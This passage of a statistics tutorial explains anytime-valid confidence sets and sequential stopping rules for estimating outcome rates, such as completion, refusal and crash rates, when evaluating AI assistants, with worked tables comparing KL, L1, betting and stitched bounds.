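| 3 | 100 | 20.8 | 11.5 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 0.380 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 29.9 | 16.1 | 9.5 | 7.7 | 0.138 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 48.4 | 25.3 | 14.1 | 7.7 | 0.0168 | 0.0140 |
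| 10 | 100 | 41.3 | 32.1 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 0.539 | 0.483 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 66.2 | 52.4 | 24.6 | 18.5 | 0.222 | 0.159 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 116.8 | 93.8 | 45.2 | 18.5 | 0.0301 | 0.0173 |
| 50 | 100 | 103.9 | 94.7 | 32.6 | 68.2 | 0.807 | 0.891 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 211.9 | 198.1 | 81.4 | 68.2 | 0.404 | 0.284 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 445.6 | 422.6 | 193.3 | 68.2 | 0.0622 | 0.0292 |

The exact set gives a tighter bound than the ball and the union bound in every row. In three of the rows with n = 100, it is also tighter than the bound for a single look, because Agrawal's radius is the same for all counts, while the exact set is smaller when the counts are more balanced. The comparison slightly favors the exact set at k = 50 and n = 100, where equal shares mean exactly two runs per outcome. With the uneven counts that equal probabilities usually produce, its value would rise from 32.6 to about 41.

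Weights of 1/2 are still safer for an evaluator who can't predict the shares. With ten outcomes and 1,000 runs, uniform weights give a threshold of 24.6 if the shares are equal and 52.4 if every run has the same outcome, while weights of 1/2 give 28.4 and 31.5.

For the L1 error, the direct bound is tighter when there are three or more outcomes. The table has one exception, k = 50 with n = 100, where an L1 bound near 0.9 is of little use. The exception does not occur with the scattered counts.

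### How the radii grow with k and n

As the number of runs n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, log n rises by 4.6. With ten outcomes, the ball's threshold rises by 41.4, nine times as much, because it has a term of (k−1) · log n. The exact set's threshold rises by half as much as the ball's, 20.7. Squaring the direct L1 bound and multiplying by n/2 puts it on the same scale. This rescaled bound rises by only 2.3, from 12.7 to 15.0, because its log n term has the coefficient 1/2 for any k. Going from ten to fifty outcomes at n = 1,000 adds 40 · log 2, or 27.7, to the rescaled bound.

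The KL set has a (1/2) · log n term for each of its k − 1 free probabilities, whereas the L1 bound has only one such term. With many categories, checking the results after every run therefore adds little to the L1 bound. At n = 1,000, Weissman's bound for a single look is 0.086 for two categories and 0.274 for fifty. The direct bound is 32% larger for two categories but only 4% larger for fifty.

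For the KL divergence, an evaluator with many categories should consider planning in advance when to look at the data. With ten looks at δ/10 each, Agrawal's bound gives thresholds of 10.6, 22.6 and 75.4 for three, ten and fifty categories, at any sample size. The exact set still has a smaller threshold for three categories at n = 1,000, but for fifty categories at n = 100,000 its threshold is more than twice Agrawal's.

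If the number of looks is open-ended, the share of δ given to each look must not fall too fast. Suppose the evaluator looks every 100 runs and halves the share each time. Each look then adds log 2 = 0.69 to the threshold, so the KL radius never falls below 0.0069. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that the interval never shrinks to zero when looks are equally spaced and the shares fall exponentially.

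### Rare outcomes and empty categories

Suppose the assistant crashes with probability 0.001, and the evaluator records only whether it crashed. The table below gives the limits on the crash rate when the observed share of crashes is also 0.001, using the weights of 1/2 for the KL set.

| Runs | Crashes | Exact KL set | Direct L1 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00004% to 1.0% | 0% to 5.8% |
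| 100,000 | 100 | 0.063% to 0.149% | 0% to 0.76% |

The L1 bound allows for a variance of 1/4, that of a fair coin, but the variance here is about 1/1,000, so even after 100,000 runs the bound can't rule out a crash rate seven times the true one. The KL divergence measures differences relative to p_i, so the KL limits tighten for a rare outcome. The sharper L1 bound from the previous section, which tests each candidate with its own variance term, lowers the upper limit at 1,000 runs only from 5.8% to 4.5%.

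Both joint bounds loosen when the evaluator lists categories that never occur. If 47 empty categories are added to the counts (700, 200, 100), the threshold of the exact set rises from 9.5 to 191 with uniform weights, and to 118 with the weights of 1/2. The L1 bound rises from 0.123 to 0.284. Separate intervals for each outcome hardly change. Their threshold rises from 7.8 to 10.6, only because δ is divided by 50 instead of 3. For this reason, *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* replaces an L1 set with separate intervals, as its algorithm isn't given the next states an action can lead to in advance. The paper calls finding an L1 bound that adapts to the number of possible outcomes a challenging problem.

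### What no method can avoid

The law of the iterated logarithm limits how tight any of these bounds can be. For large n, n · KL(p̂_n‖p) is about half the chi-squared statistic, which reaches about 2 log log n infinitely often under the law. The largest values of n · KL therefore grow like log log n, with a constant of 1 for any number of outcomes. *An Asymptotic Law of the Iterated Logarithm for KL_inf* (2026) proves the same constant for a related quantity, the smallest KL divergence from the empirical distribution to any distribution with a given mean.

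This leaves open whether some estimate other than p̂_n could do better. Duchi and Haque (2024), in *An information-theoretic lower bound in time-uniform estimation*, show that none can. They hide an infinite string of bits in the unknown parameter, so that two parameters whose strings first differ at bit j are at least about 3^(−j) apart. An estimate that stays within its error bound at every sample size would eventually reveal every bit. Let n_j be the sample size at which it reveals bit j. Parameters that agree up to bit j have a KL divergence of at most Δ_j, which is of order 9^(−j). Averaged over the possible strings, and given that the earlier bits were right, the probability of getting bit j wrong is at least

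(1/4) · exp(−n_j Δ_j/(1 − δ)).

These probabilities must have a finite sum, or the estimate would fail too often. So n_j must exceed (1 − δ) · log j/Δ_j for infinitely many j. Resolving a difference of 3^(−j) therefore takes about 9^j · log j samples instead of 9^j. Since j is proportional to log n, the error bound can't shrink faster than √(log log n/n).

The result concerns infinitely many sample sizes, so it does not limit an evaluation that must end by run 1,000. However, Vovk and Wang (2026) prove in *Confidence intervals for causal effects in sequential decision making* that intervals for an action's effect need the iterated logarithm even when the total number of steps is fixed, if the choice of action at each step may depend on earlier results. The number of observations of that action then depends on the data. The same applies to an evaluator who divides 1,000 runs between two assistants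 according to how each is doing.

### When stitching overtakes the mixture

At a billion runs, the unavoidable term, log log n, is only 3.0, while the corresponding term in the exact set for three outcomes, log n, is 20.7. A stitched bound must therefore eventually become narrower, but the number of runs this takes depends heavily on the constants. For the L1 error with three outcomes, the closed form of Howard and colleagues becomes narrower than the direct bound at about 330,000 runs if r = 1, and at about 84 million if the evaluator tuned r for 1,000 runs. Even at a billion runs, it is only 12% narrower than the direct bound with r = 1. The stitched L1 bound in *Unifying PAC and Regret* has larger constants and needs about 10^20 runs to become narrower than the direct bound with r = 1.

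For the KL divergence, stitching becomes tighter than the exact set at a smaller sample size when there are more outcomes. With Agrawal's bound and doubling epochs, this first happens at 262,144 runs for three outcomes and at 2,048 for ten. The stitched radius stays constant within each epoch, so the exact set becomes tighter again before the epoch ends. Stitching is tighter at every sample size only from about 3.5 × 10^13 runs for three outcomes, but from about a million for ten. At n = 100,000, stitching gives thresholds of 43 for ten outcomes and 129 for fifty, both below the exact set's thresholds in the first table.

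*How to Shrink Confidence Sets for Many Equivalent Discrete Distributions?* (2024) gives the usual rule of thumb that mixtures are tighter for small to moderate sample sizes and stitching is better asymptotically. Almost any evaluation of an assistant counts as moderate when there are three outcomes, but 100,000 runs is already large when there are fifty.

### Simulated comparisons

In the simulations from the previous section, Ryu and Wornell also tested the Sison–Glaz method, a standard way to compute simultaneous intervals for categorical data at a fixed sample size. Its sets were extremely small, but they contained the true distribution much less often than the nominal 95% because the method relies on a large-sample approximation. Small sets are therefore a reason to choose a method only if its coverage has been checked.

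In another simulation, they drew balls without replacement from an urn with 600 red, 250 green and 150 blue balls until the confidence intervals established the ranking of the colours by frequency. Over 1,000 random draw orders, their confidence set established the ranking about 26% faster on average than an earlier confidence sequence by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas.

Kueffner and colleagues measured how tightly each method bounds an expected value, which is closer to what an evaluator usually wants. They assigned a random value to each outcome and tracked the bounds over 100,000 samples at 90% confidence. With nearly uniform distributions over 2 and 50 outcomes, the joint test-martingale set was always among the best methods, and it was sometimes tighter than Clopper–Pearson intervals computed for a single look. Ryu and Wornell found that separate intervals did better in the long run, but their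 simulations measured the volume of the set, so the results need not conflict. When separate intervals are used to bound an expected value, they allow many outcomes' probabilities to be near their limits at once, which the joint set rules out.

They then used the methods to estimate the probability of reaching a goal in models where each action leads to a random next state. A score of 1 would mean that a method needed the fewest samples on every model.

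| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Joint test-martingale set | 1.3 |
| Separate mixtures, uniform weights | 1.5 |
| Stitched Hoeffding bound | 2.2 |
| Hoeffding bound with a share for every sample size | 3.3 |
| Earlier method with error shares that halve | 50 |

The 50 overstates what better bounds alone can achieve, because the earlier method also collects far more data before its first look and chooses its actions differently. The other four rows differ only in the bound.

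One of their formulas needs a correction before use, because it has the sceptic bet according to the shares observed so far, with no imagined runs added. The sceptic then stakes nothing on an outcome that has not occurred, loses everything when it first appears, and can never reject any candidate afterwards. The weights of 1/2 avoid this by adding half a run to each count.

### When to merge categories

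Merging categories is worthwhile when the decision depends only on the merged groups. If the evaluator cares only about the completion rate, "failed" and "refused" can become one category. At 1,000 runs, this lowers the threshold from 9.5 to 6.3 and narrows the interval for the completion rate from 12.6 to 10.3 percentage points. Merging categories that will probably stay empty also makes sense if they would lead to the same decision. A rare outcome with serious consequences should keep its own category, because an evaluator who counts crashes as failures can conclude only that crashes are no more common than failures overall.

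The evaluator must choose which outcomes to merge before seeing the data. Suppose the previous version of an assistant produced each of fifty outcomes 2% of the time, and the new version is identical. After 1,000 runs, the evaluator groups together every outcome that appeared in more than 2% of them. By chance alone, that group's share of the runs will be about 8.8 percentage points above its true probability. The direct bound for two outcomes allows only 5.7 points, so the evaluator will almost always report a change that did not happen. The bound for fifty outcomes allows 14.2 points and covers every possible grouping.

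The textbook practice of pooling categories with small counts breaks the same rule if the evaluator chooses which categories to pool after seeing the counts.

A confidence set that covers all of p jointly remains valid if the evaluator merges categories later, provided they keep the threshold for the original k. An evaluator who also wants a lower threshold for one merged category, chosen in advance, can split δ evenly between that category and the joint set. In the running example, the thresholds become 7.0 for the completion rate and 10.2 for everything else.

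## Turning the bound into an interval for a rate or an average score

A confidence set for p is a region of probability vectors, but most decisions depend on a single number, such as the refusal rate or an average score. If each outcome i has a score u_i, the true average score is Σ_i p_i u_i. When p lies in the confidence set, this average lies between the smallest and largest values of Σ_i q_i u_i over all vectors q in the set. A rate is the special case in which one outcome scores 1 and the others score 0.

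Suppose the evaluator gives the assistant 1 point for a completed task, half a point for a refusal and nothing for a failure. The 1,000 runs then average 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.750.

### Finding the highest and lowest averages

For the counts (700, 200, 100), the exact mixture set is a KL ball, KL(p̂_n‖p) ≤ ε with ε = 0.0095. Filippi, Cappé and Garivier (2010), in *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show how to maximise a score over such a ball. Introduce a multiplier λ for the limit on the divergence and a multiplier ν for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to p_i to zero gives u_i + λp̂_i/p_i = ν, and therefore

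p_i = λ p̂_i/(ν − u_i).

The best distribution thus raises the observed shares of high-scoring outcomes and lowers the others. Since λ only makes the probabilities add up to 1, ν is the one unknown left. Substituting the solution into the KL divergence gives

f(ν) = Σ_i p̂_i log(ν − u_i) + log Σ_i p̂_i/(ν − u_i).

As ν rises from the largest score towards infinity, f falls from infinity to 0, so exactly one ν satisfies f(ν) = ε. Filippi and colleagues find it with Newton's method, and Kueffner and colleagues use bisection on an equivalent formula. In the example, ν is 3.39. To find the lowest average, the evaluator reverses the sign of every score and repeats the search.

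For small ε, the half-width of the interval is close to √(2εσ²), where σ² is the variance of the observed scores. Here σ² is 0.1625, which gives 0.056.

With the L1 ball, the evaluator can compute the interval without a search. Probability moved from one outcome to another counts twice in the L1 error, so a radius of ε allows the evaluator to move a total of ε/2. To maximise the average, the evaluator moves it from the worst outcome to the best. If the worst outcome has less than ε/2, the rest comes from the next worst. The direct L1 bound for the example is 0.123, so the evaluator can move 0.061.

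| Distribution | Done | Failed | Refused | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.750 |
| Highest in the KL set | 0.758 | 0.153 | 0.090 | 0.803 |
| Lowest in the KL set | 0.638 | 0.255 | 0.106 | 0.692 |
| Highest in the L1 ball | 0.761 | 0.139 | 0.100 | 0.811 |
| Lowest in the L1 ball | 0.639 | 0.261 | 0.100 | 0.689 |

The L1 interval is wider because it depends only on the gap between the best and worst scores, not on how much the observed scores vary. The extreme distribution in an L1 ball can also jump when the scores change slightly. If a refusal scores slightly above a failure and the evaluator lowers it to slightly below, the whole 0.061 comes from refusals instead of failures. The limits on the average still change smoothly, but Filippi and colleagues count the jump as a drawback for algorithms that act on the extreme distribution itself.

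### Every score at once

The interval for any score can be wrong only if p is outside the confidence set. With probability at least 1 − δ, p is in the set at every sample size, so the intervals for all scores are correct simultaneously at all of those sizes. The evaluator may therefore choose the scores after seeing the data.

For example, a manager reads the results and decides that a refusal deserves full credit. The observed average becomes 0.800, with limits of 0.741 and 0.851 from the same KL set. The same 95% guarantee covers both this interval and the original one, even if the manager chose the new scores to make the assistant look better. The scores must still refer to the recorded outcomes, so if the manager wants to distinguish mild failures from severe ones, the evaluator needs a set with four categories.

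The set is wider because it must cover all these scores at once, including those nobody will use. An evaluator who chooses one score before the first run can get a narrower interval.

### Betting on a single score

A confidence sequence for the mean of one score needs a test martingale for each candidate mean m. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2023), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe it as a game. A gambler starts with one dollar, and before each run chooses a bet λ between −1/(1−m) and 1/m, using only the earlier scores. After a score x between 0 and 1, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

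1 + λ(x − m).

If the true mean is m, the expected factor is 1 for any bet, and the limits on λ keep the wealth nonnegative. The wealth is therefore a test martingale, which gives a confidence sequence as before.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest the bet that would have made the wealth grow fastest on the scores so far, which is approximately

λ = (μ̂ − m)/(σ̂² + (μ̂ − m)²),

where μ̂ and σ̂² are the observed mean and variance. Against m = 0.70 in the example, this gives λ = 0.05/0.165 = 0.30. A completed task then multiplies the wealth by 1.09, a refusal by 0.94 and a failure by 0.79. A gambler who happened to make this bet from the start would end the 1,000 runs with more than a thousand dollars, far above the twenty needed to reject 0.70. When the scores vary little, the formula gives larger bets, so the interval narrows faster. Hoeffding's inequality does not adapt in this way.

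A gambler who doesn't want to estimate the best bet can spread the dollar over all of them. We can write the factor as

θ · x/m + (1 − θ) · (1 − x)/(1 − m), where θ = m + λm(1 − m)

runs from 0 to 1. This is the return on a portfolio with a share θ in one asset and the rest in another. Averaging the final wealth over θ with uniform weights gives Cover's universal portfolio, a method from the theory of investment. Its wealth is at least 1/(n+1) of what the best fixed θ would have earned, by the same argument that the earlier section used for fractional scores. *STaR-Bets* (2025) credits confidence sequences based on universal portfolios, due to Orabona and Jun, with state-of-the-art performance.

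The betting interval and the interval from the KL set have the same form. Let KL_inf(m) be the smallest KL divergence from p̂_n to any distribution of scores between 0 and 1 with mean m. Honda and Takemura proved in 2010 that the best fixed bet against m earns exactly exp(n · KL_inf(m)), and *Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints* (Shekhar and Agrawal, 2026) extends the result to vectors of scores. A mean m is attainable within a KL ball of radius ε exactly when KL_inf(m) ≤ ε. (Allowing scores other than 0, 0.5 and 1 makes no difference, because the closest distribution adds weight only at 0 or 1.) Both intervals therefore consist of the m for which n · KL_inf(m) is below a threshold, which is 9.5 for the joint set and 6.3 for the universal portfolio.

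The table compares the intervals at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* (2026) proves that a threshold of log(1/δ) is enough for a one-sided limit at a fixed sample size. The second row applies this result to each side at δ/2, so its threshold is log(2/δ) = 3.7.

| Method | Average score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| One look, normal approximation | 0.725 to 0.775 | 0.081 to 0.119 |
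| One look, guaranteed | 0.714 to 0.783 | 0.076 to 0.128 |
| Every look, one score (universal portfolio) | 0.703 to 0.793 | 0.069 to 0.138 |
| Every look, every score (exact KL set) | 0.692 to 0.803 | 0.064 to 0.146 |
| Every look, every score (direct L1 bound) | 0.689 to 0.811 | 0.039 to 0.161 |

For the refusal rate, each run scores 0 or 1, and the universal portfolio reduces to the two-outcome mixture set with uniform weights. This set has a half-width of 0.035, compared with 0.041 for the three-outcome set and 0.019 for the ordinary interval. Allowing unlimited looks therefore adds 0.016 to the ordinary half-width, and including the third outcome adds another 0.006.

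Fixing the score in advance narrows the interval only if the evaluator also uses a sharp bound. Proposition 2 of Jonsson and colleagues, the closed form for scores between 0 and 1, gives an interval of 0.683 to 0.810 for the average score. This is wider than the interval from the joint set, even though the joint set covers every score. The closed form gives a wider interval because it uses the worst-case loss against the best bet and replaces the three-valued scores with a two-outcome distribution of the same mean, which has a larger variance.

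An evaluator with a short list of m scores can give each one an error level of δ/m. This raises the threshold from 6.3 to 6.3 + log m, which reaches the joint set's threshold of 9.5 at about 25 scores. With ten equally common outcomes, the joint threshold is 24.6, and the list could contain roughly a hundred million scores before the joint set became the better choice. With many outcomes, the main reason to use the joint set is therefore that the evaluator cannot write the list in advance.

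The universal portfolio's threshold grows like (1/2) · log n for typical data, so it eventually exceeds the unavoidable log log n. The regret, R_n, is the logarithm of the factor by which a gambler's wealth trails that of the best fixed bet. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (2026) gives the resulting interval a width of order √((log(1/δ) + R_n)/n). It shows that for bounded scores a single mixture can keep the regret to order log n on every sequence and to order log log n with probability 1. A low regret does not guarantee the narrowest interval at a given n, and *STaR-Bets* argues that it is probably the wrong target for small samples.

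### An outcome that has never occurred

Suppose the assistant has not crashed in n runs, and let b be the true crash rate. If the evaluator had fixed n in advance, the calculation would be simple. A crash rate of b produces n clean runs with probability (1 − b)^n, and the evaluator rejects b when this is at most δ. Since −log(1 − b) ≥ b, the rate is at most

log(1/δ)/n,

which is about 3/n at δ = 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 runs it gives 0.30%.

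For unlimited looks, take the two-outcome mixture with uniform weights. Averaged over all crash rates q, the probability of n clean runs is ∫(1 − q)^n dq = 1/(n+1), so the wealth against b is

M_n(b) = 1/((n+1)(1 − b)^n).

The set keeps b while this is below 1/δ, which means −n · log(1 − b) < log((n+1)/δ). Hence

b < (log(n+1) + log(1/δ))/n.

At n = 1,000 the limit is 0.99%, about 3.3 times the rule of three. Weights of 1/2 lower it to 0.70%.

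An evaluator can check the limit after every run without needing the extra log(n+1). The most extreme bet in the game of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, λ = −1/(1−b), multiplies the wealth by 1/(1−b) after each clean run and loses everything at the first crash. This is still a test martingale, and while there are no crashes, it gives exactly the rule of three. The rule of three is therefore anytime-valid, provided the evaluator stops updating it at the first crash. The best limit reached before then remains valid but can never improve. If the first crash comes on run 100, the limit stays at about 3% even if the next million runs are clean.

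The uniform mixture adds the log(n+1) term, but it lets the evaluator learn from the runs after a crash. To get most of both benefits, the evaluator can put half of the dollar on the extreme bet and half on the uniform mixture. The limit before any crash is then log(2/δ)/n, and after a crash the split adds only log 2 to the mixture's threshold.

| Clean runs | Rule of three | Half and half | Weights of 1/2 | Uniform weights |
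|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.9% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.37% | 0.70% | 0.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.037% | 0.082% | 0.12% |

An unobserved outcome also needs separate treatment when the evaluator computes an average score. The formula p_i = λp̂_i/(ν − u_i) always gives it probability zero, but the KL set allows it some probability. Filippi and colleagues work out when the extreme distribution uses this freedom. When maximising, let v be the score of the best unobserved outcome. If v is higher than every observed score and f(v) < ε, that outcome receives the probability

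r = 1 − exp(f(v) − ε),

and the observed outcomes share the rest according to the formula with ν = v. Otherwise it receives nothing.

Suppose the evaluator listed crashes as a fourth outcome from the start and scores each one −5. For the counts (700, 200, 100, 0), the exact set has ε = 0.0153. Reversing the signs to find the lowest average gives f(5) = 0.0028, so crashes have probability 1.25% in the worst case, and the lower limit on the average score is 0.648. Under the direct L1 bound, the worst case moves 6.5% of the probability from completed tasks to crashes, which gives a lower limit of 0.361.

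The two methods differ more with more data. If the shares stay the same and the assistant still hasn't crashed after about 7,000 runs, the distribution with the lowest average in the KL set no longer includes any crashes. The set still allows crashes, but they are now an inefficient way to lower the average, because giving them a small probability r adds about r to the KL divergence, while shifting r among the observed outcomes adds only an amount proportional to r². In the L1 ball, moving probability to crashes adds no more distance than moving it between observed outcomes, so the worst case at 7,000 runs still has a crash rate of 2.6%.

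Filippi and colleagues identified this difference as a large part of their learning algorithm's advantage over an earlier one that used L1 balls. Such algorithms choose actions as if the most favourable distribution that the data allow were the true one. With an L1 ball, that distribution keeps giving probability to a valuable state that an action has never led to. In 20 simulated repetitions on each of two standard test problems, the KL version lost less reward on average while learning.

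### Bounding the value of an action

When an agent plans several steps ahead, the scores depend on the data. In a Markov decision process, the agent chooses an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a random next state, which follows a categorical distribution. The value of the action is its expected reward plus the average value of the next state. The score of each next state is the value of acting well from there, which the agent also has to estimate. Since these scores can't be fixed in advance, the bound has to hold for all scores at once.

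The algorithm of Jonsson and colleagues, MDP-GapE, plans by simulating sequences of H actions from the current state. It keeps a KL set for the next-state probabilities of each action in each situation it has visited, and works backwards from the last step. The upper limit on an action's value is

upper limit on its reward + γ · max over p in the set of Σ_i p_i U_i,

where γ discounts later rewards and U_i is the highest upper limit of any action in next state i. The lower limit uses the minimum over the set and the lower limits in the next states. If all the sets contain the true probabilities and the limits for the next step are correct, the limits for this step are correct too, and so on back to the first action.

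The algorithm then compares the possible first actions. Its current favourite is the action with the smallest worst-case shortfall against the best alternative, and the challenger is the other action with the highest upper limit. The next simulation starts with whichever of the two has the wider interval, then takes the action with the highest upper limit at every later step. The algorithm stops when the challenger's upper limit exceeds the favourite's lower limit by less than a tolerance η. If the sets are correct, the favourite is then within η of the best action. The next section applies a similar data-dependent stopping rule to evaluations.

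In 2020, Jonsson and colleagues tested MDP-GapE on random decision problems with 200 states, five actions and two possible next states for each action, at δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.7. They ran 200 simulations for each tolerance and counted every simulated step.

| Tolerance η | Steps ahead | Largest actual error | Median steps simulated | Most steps simulated | Sparse Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
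| 1 | 6 | 0.06 | 6,300 | 19,000 | 8 × 10⁹ |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.004 | 55,000 | 220,000 | 1 × 10¹³ |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.0029 | 340,000 | 2.3 million | 3 × 10¹⁶ |

Sparse Sampling, an older method with the same kind of guarantee, fixes the number of simulations in advance. Jonsson and colleagues say that MDP-GapE needs an order of magnitude fewer simulations, but in their own figures the difference is a factor of at least 400,000. The comparison favours MDP-GapE, which was run with the reduced thresholds mentioned earlier, while the figures for Sparse Sampling come from its theoretical guarantee. A tolerance of 1 is also large when the total discounted reward cannot exceed 3.3.

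The theory predicted that the number of steps would grow as (1/η)^8.4 in these problems. Jonsson and colleagues measured an exponent of about 3.9, and the medians in the table grow even more slowly, with an exponent of about 2.5. But the guaranteed number of simulations grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, because each further step multiplies the number of possible situations by ten.

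Other planning methods from this period often had no valid guarantee for repeated looks. Kueffner and colleagues examined seven earlier works that estimate the probability of reaching a goal in a decision process by alternating between sampling and computing intervals. Six reused the full error level in every round, which invalidates their proofs for the reason given in the first section. The seventh divided the error level among the rounds.

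Kueffner and colleagues instead divide the error level among the state–action pairs first and give each pair its own confidence sequence. The algorithm can then update its limits after every simulated step and use them to choose where to sample next without affecting the guarantee.

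## Deciding when to stop evaluating one model or policy

A confidence sequence is valid under every stopping rule, so an evaluator can even change the rule halfway through. Before the first run, however, the evaluator must fix the list of outcomes, the instructions for grading a run, the error level δ, the bound and its weights, and a budget of N runs. The pseudocode below monitors the refusal rate, where L is a limit on that rate and w is a target width for its interval.

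```
fix outcomes, grading, δ, bound, L, w, N
all counts = 0, low = 0, high = 1, verdict = "undecided"

for n = 1 to N:
    run the assistant on a fresh random task and grade the result
    add 1 to the count of that outcome
    [a, b] = interval for the refusal rate from the confidence set
    low = max(low, a), high = min(high, b)

    if low > high:      verdict = "check the assumptions", stop
    if high < L:        verdict = "below the limit",       stop
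    if low ≥ L:         verdict = "not below the limit",   stop
    if high - low ≤ w:  verdict = "precise enough",        stop

report verdict, low, high, counts, n, δ and the stopping rule
```

An evaluator who only wants a verdict on the limit can delete the line with w, and one who only wants a precise estimate can delete the two lines with L. The algorithm in Mohandas has the same structure, with the verdicts "feasible", "infeasible" and "undecided", but its radius is not valid and has to be replaced with one that is.

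With the two-outcome mixture and uniform weights, the evaluator can apply the limit rule by tracking only the sceptic's wealth against L. After r refusals in n runs, another refusal multiplies the wealth by (r+1)/((n+2)L), and any other outcome multiplies it by (n−r+1)/((n+2)(1−L)). When the wealth reaches 1/δ, the confidence set excludes L, and the evaluator concludes that the true refusal rate is on the same side of L as the observed rate.

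### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Suppose the evaluator wants an L1 radius of 0.1, which puts the estimated share of every outcome and group of outcomes within five percentage points of its true probability. For three outcomes and δ = 0.05, the bounds reach this radius after the following numbers of runs. The row for the exact set assumes shares of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

| Bound | Runs needed |
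|---|---|
| Weissman's bound, one look | 958 |
| Direct L1 bound, r = 94 | 1,166 |
| Direct L1 bound, r = 1 | 1,555 |
| Pinsker's inequality on the exact KL set | 2,045 |
| Pinsker's inequality on the KL ball | 3,753 |

The radius of the direct bound depends only on n, k and δ, so the evaluator can work out before the first run that this rule will stop at 1,555 runs. The sample size is therefore fixed in advance, and Weissman's bound for a fixed sample size needs only 958 runs. An evaluator with no other reason to look at the data early should therefore plan 958 runs and look once, at the end. The direct bound needs 597 more runs because it remains valid if the evaluator stops earlier or later for some other reason.

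Anytime validity is essential when the width depends on the data. Suppose an evaluator stops when the interval for the refusal rate is four percentage points wide. With the two-outcome mixture, this takes about 3,300 runs if the rate is 10% and about 9,200 if it is 50%. The evaluator can't choose the right sample size in advance because they don't know the rate.

### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

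Now take the question "is the refusal rate below 15%?" and suppose the true rate is q. A sceptic who knew q and bet against the limit L would gain KL(q‖L) in log wealth per run on average, where the divergence is between two-outcome distributions. The mixture's wealth trails that of the hindsight bettor by a factor whose logarithm we call the mixture cost. The evaluation therefore stops when n · KL(q‖L) minus this cost reaches log(1/δ), which gives an expected stopping time of roughly

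n ≈ (log(1/δ) + mixture cost)/KL(q‖L).

With uniform weights, the mixture term is about (1/2) · log(n/(2πq(1−q))). It depends only weakly on n, so a few rounds of trial and error solve the equation. For q = 0.10 and L = 0.15, the divergence is 0.0109 and the mixture term is 3.48, which gives (3.00 + 3.48)/0.0109, or about 594 runs. Individual evaluations vary widely around this figure, with a standard deviation of about 300 runs.

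No method can remove the first term. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) considers all tests that reject a true hypothesis with probability at most δ and always eventually reject a false one. It proves that the expected number of samples is at least log(1/δ) divided by the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution to any distribution that satisfies the hypothesis. The table compares this lower bound with the mixture.

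| True refusal rate | KL to the 15% limit | Minimum expected runs | Two-outcome mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0507 | 59 | 118 |
| 10% | 0.0109 | 275 | 594 |
| 12% | 0.0037 | 800 | 1,860 |
| 14% | 0.0004 | 7,500 | 20,250 |
| 20% | 0.0090 | 332 | 693 |
| 30% | 0.0720 | 42 | 69 |

Halving the distance between the true rate and the limit roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. If the true rate is exactly 15%, there is at least a 95% chance that the evaluation never produces a verdict. Agrawal and colleagues also show that very close to the limit, the minimum number of runs rises to the order of log log(1/KL)/KL, because of the same iterated logarithm that limits how narrow confidence sequences can be.

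The evaluator can reduce the mixture cost by asking only whether the true rate is below the 15% limit. If the true rate is 15% or more, only the verdict "below the limit" can be wrong, so a test for that verdict can use all of δ. For this test, the sceptic spreads the dollar only over rates below 15%. None of these bets makes money on average when the true rate is 15% or more, so the total wealth is a test supermartingale for all such rates at once. Concentrating the dollar on 15% of the range lowers the cost by log(1/0.15) = 1.90. The next table shows the effect for a true rate of 10%, with results for several other methods.

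| Method | Approximate runs to certify "below 15%" |
|---|---|
| Single bet on a rate of 10% | 275 |
| Mixture over rates below 15% | 402 |
| Two-outcome mixture | 594 |
| Exact set for three outcomes | 859 |
| Direct L1 bound, r = 1 | 1,555 |
| Hoeffding bound with a share of δ for every n | 4,172 |

The last row uses a radius from *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which applies the limit rule to claims about the internal mechanisms of neural networks. The guarantee is valid, but the union bound over sample sizes widens the radius, so the evaluation needs more samples before it can stop.

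The single bet in the first row is fast only if the guess is good. If the true rate is 12%, it needs about 1,820 runs, nearly as many as the two-outcome mixture. Above 12.4%, the bet's accumulated evidence tends to shrink with more runs, so it may never certify a rate that is below the limit.

Sequential testing does not always save runs. At a true rate of 10%, a conventional fixed-size test needs about 380 runs for a 90% chance of certifying the rate, while the one-sided mixture needs 402. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) measures the saving as one minus the ratio of the expected number of runs to the fixed number. By this measure, the saving is −6% at a true rate of 10% but 80% at 5%, where the one-sided mixture needs about 76 runs. At 12%, the fixed test fails to certify the rate about half the time, whereas the sequential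 test continues to about 1,300 runs and then succeeds.

### Testing one rate against another

The sequential probability ratio test, which Wald developed in the 1940s, needs fewer runs because it only has to distinguish between two rates. It tracks the likelihood ratio of the two and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or a lower threshold. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error probabilities has a smaller expected sample size at either rate.

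*AgentAssay* (2026) uses this test to check software agents after an update. In its example, the agent should pass 90% of trials, and a drop to 80% counts as a regression. The test is allowed a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a regressed one. According to the paper, a fixed-size test needs about 109 trials, while the sequential test needs 52 on average for a good agent and 34 for a regressed one.

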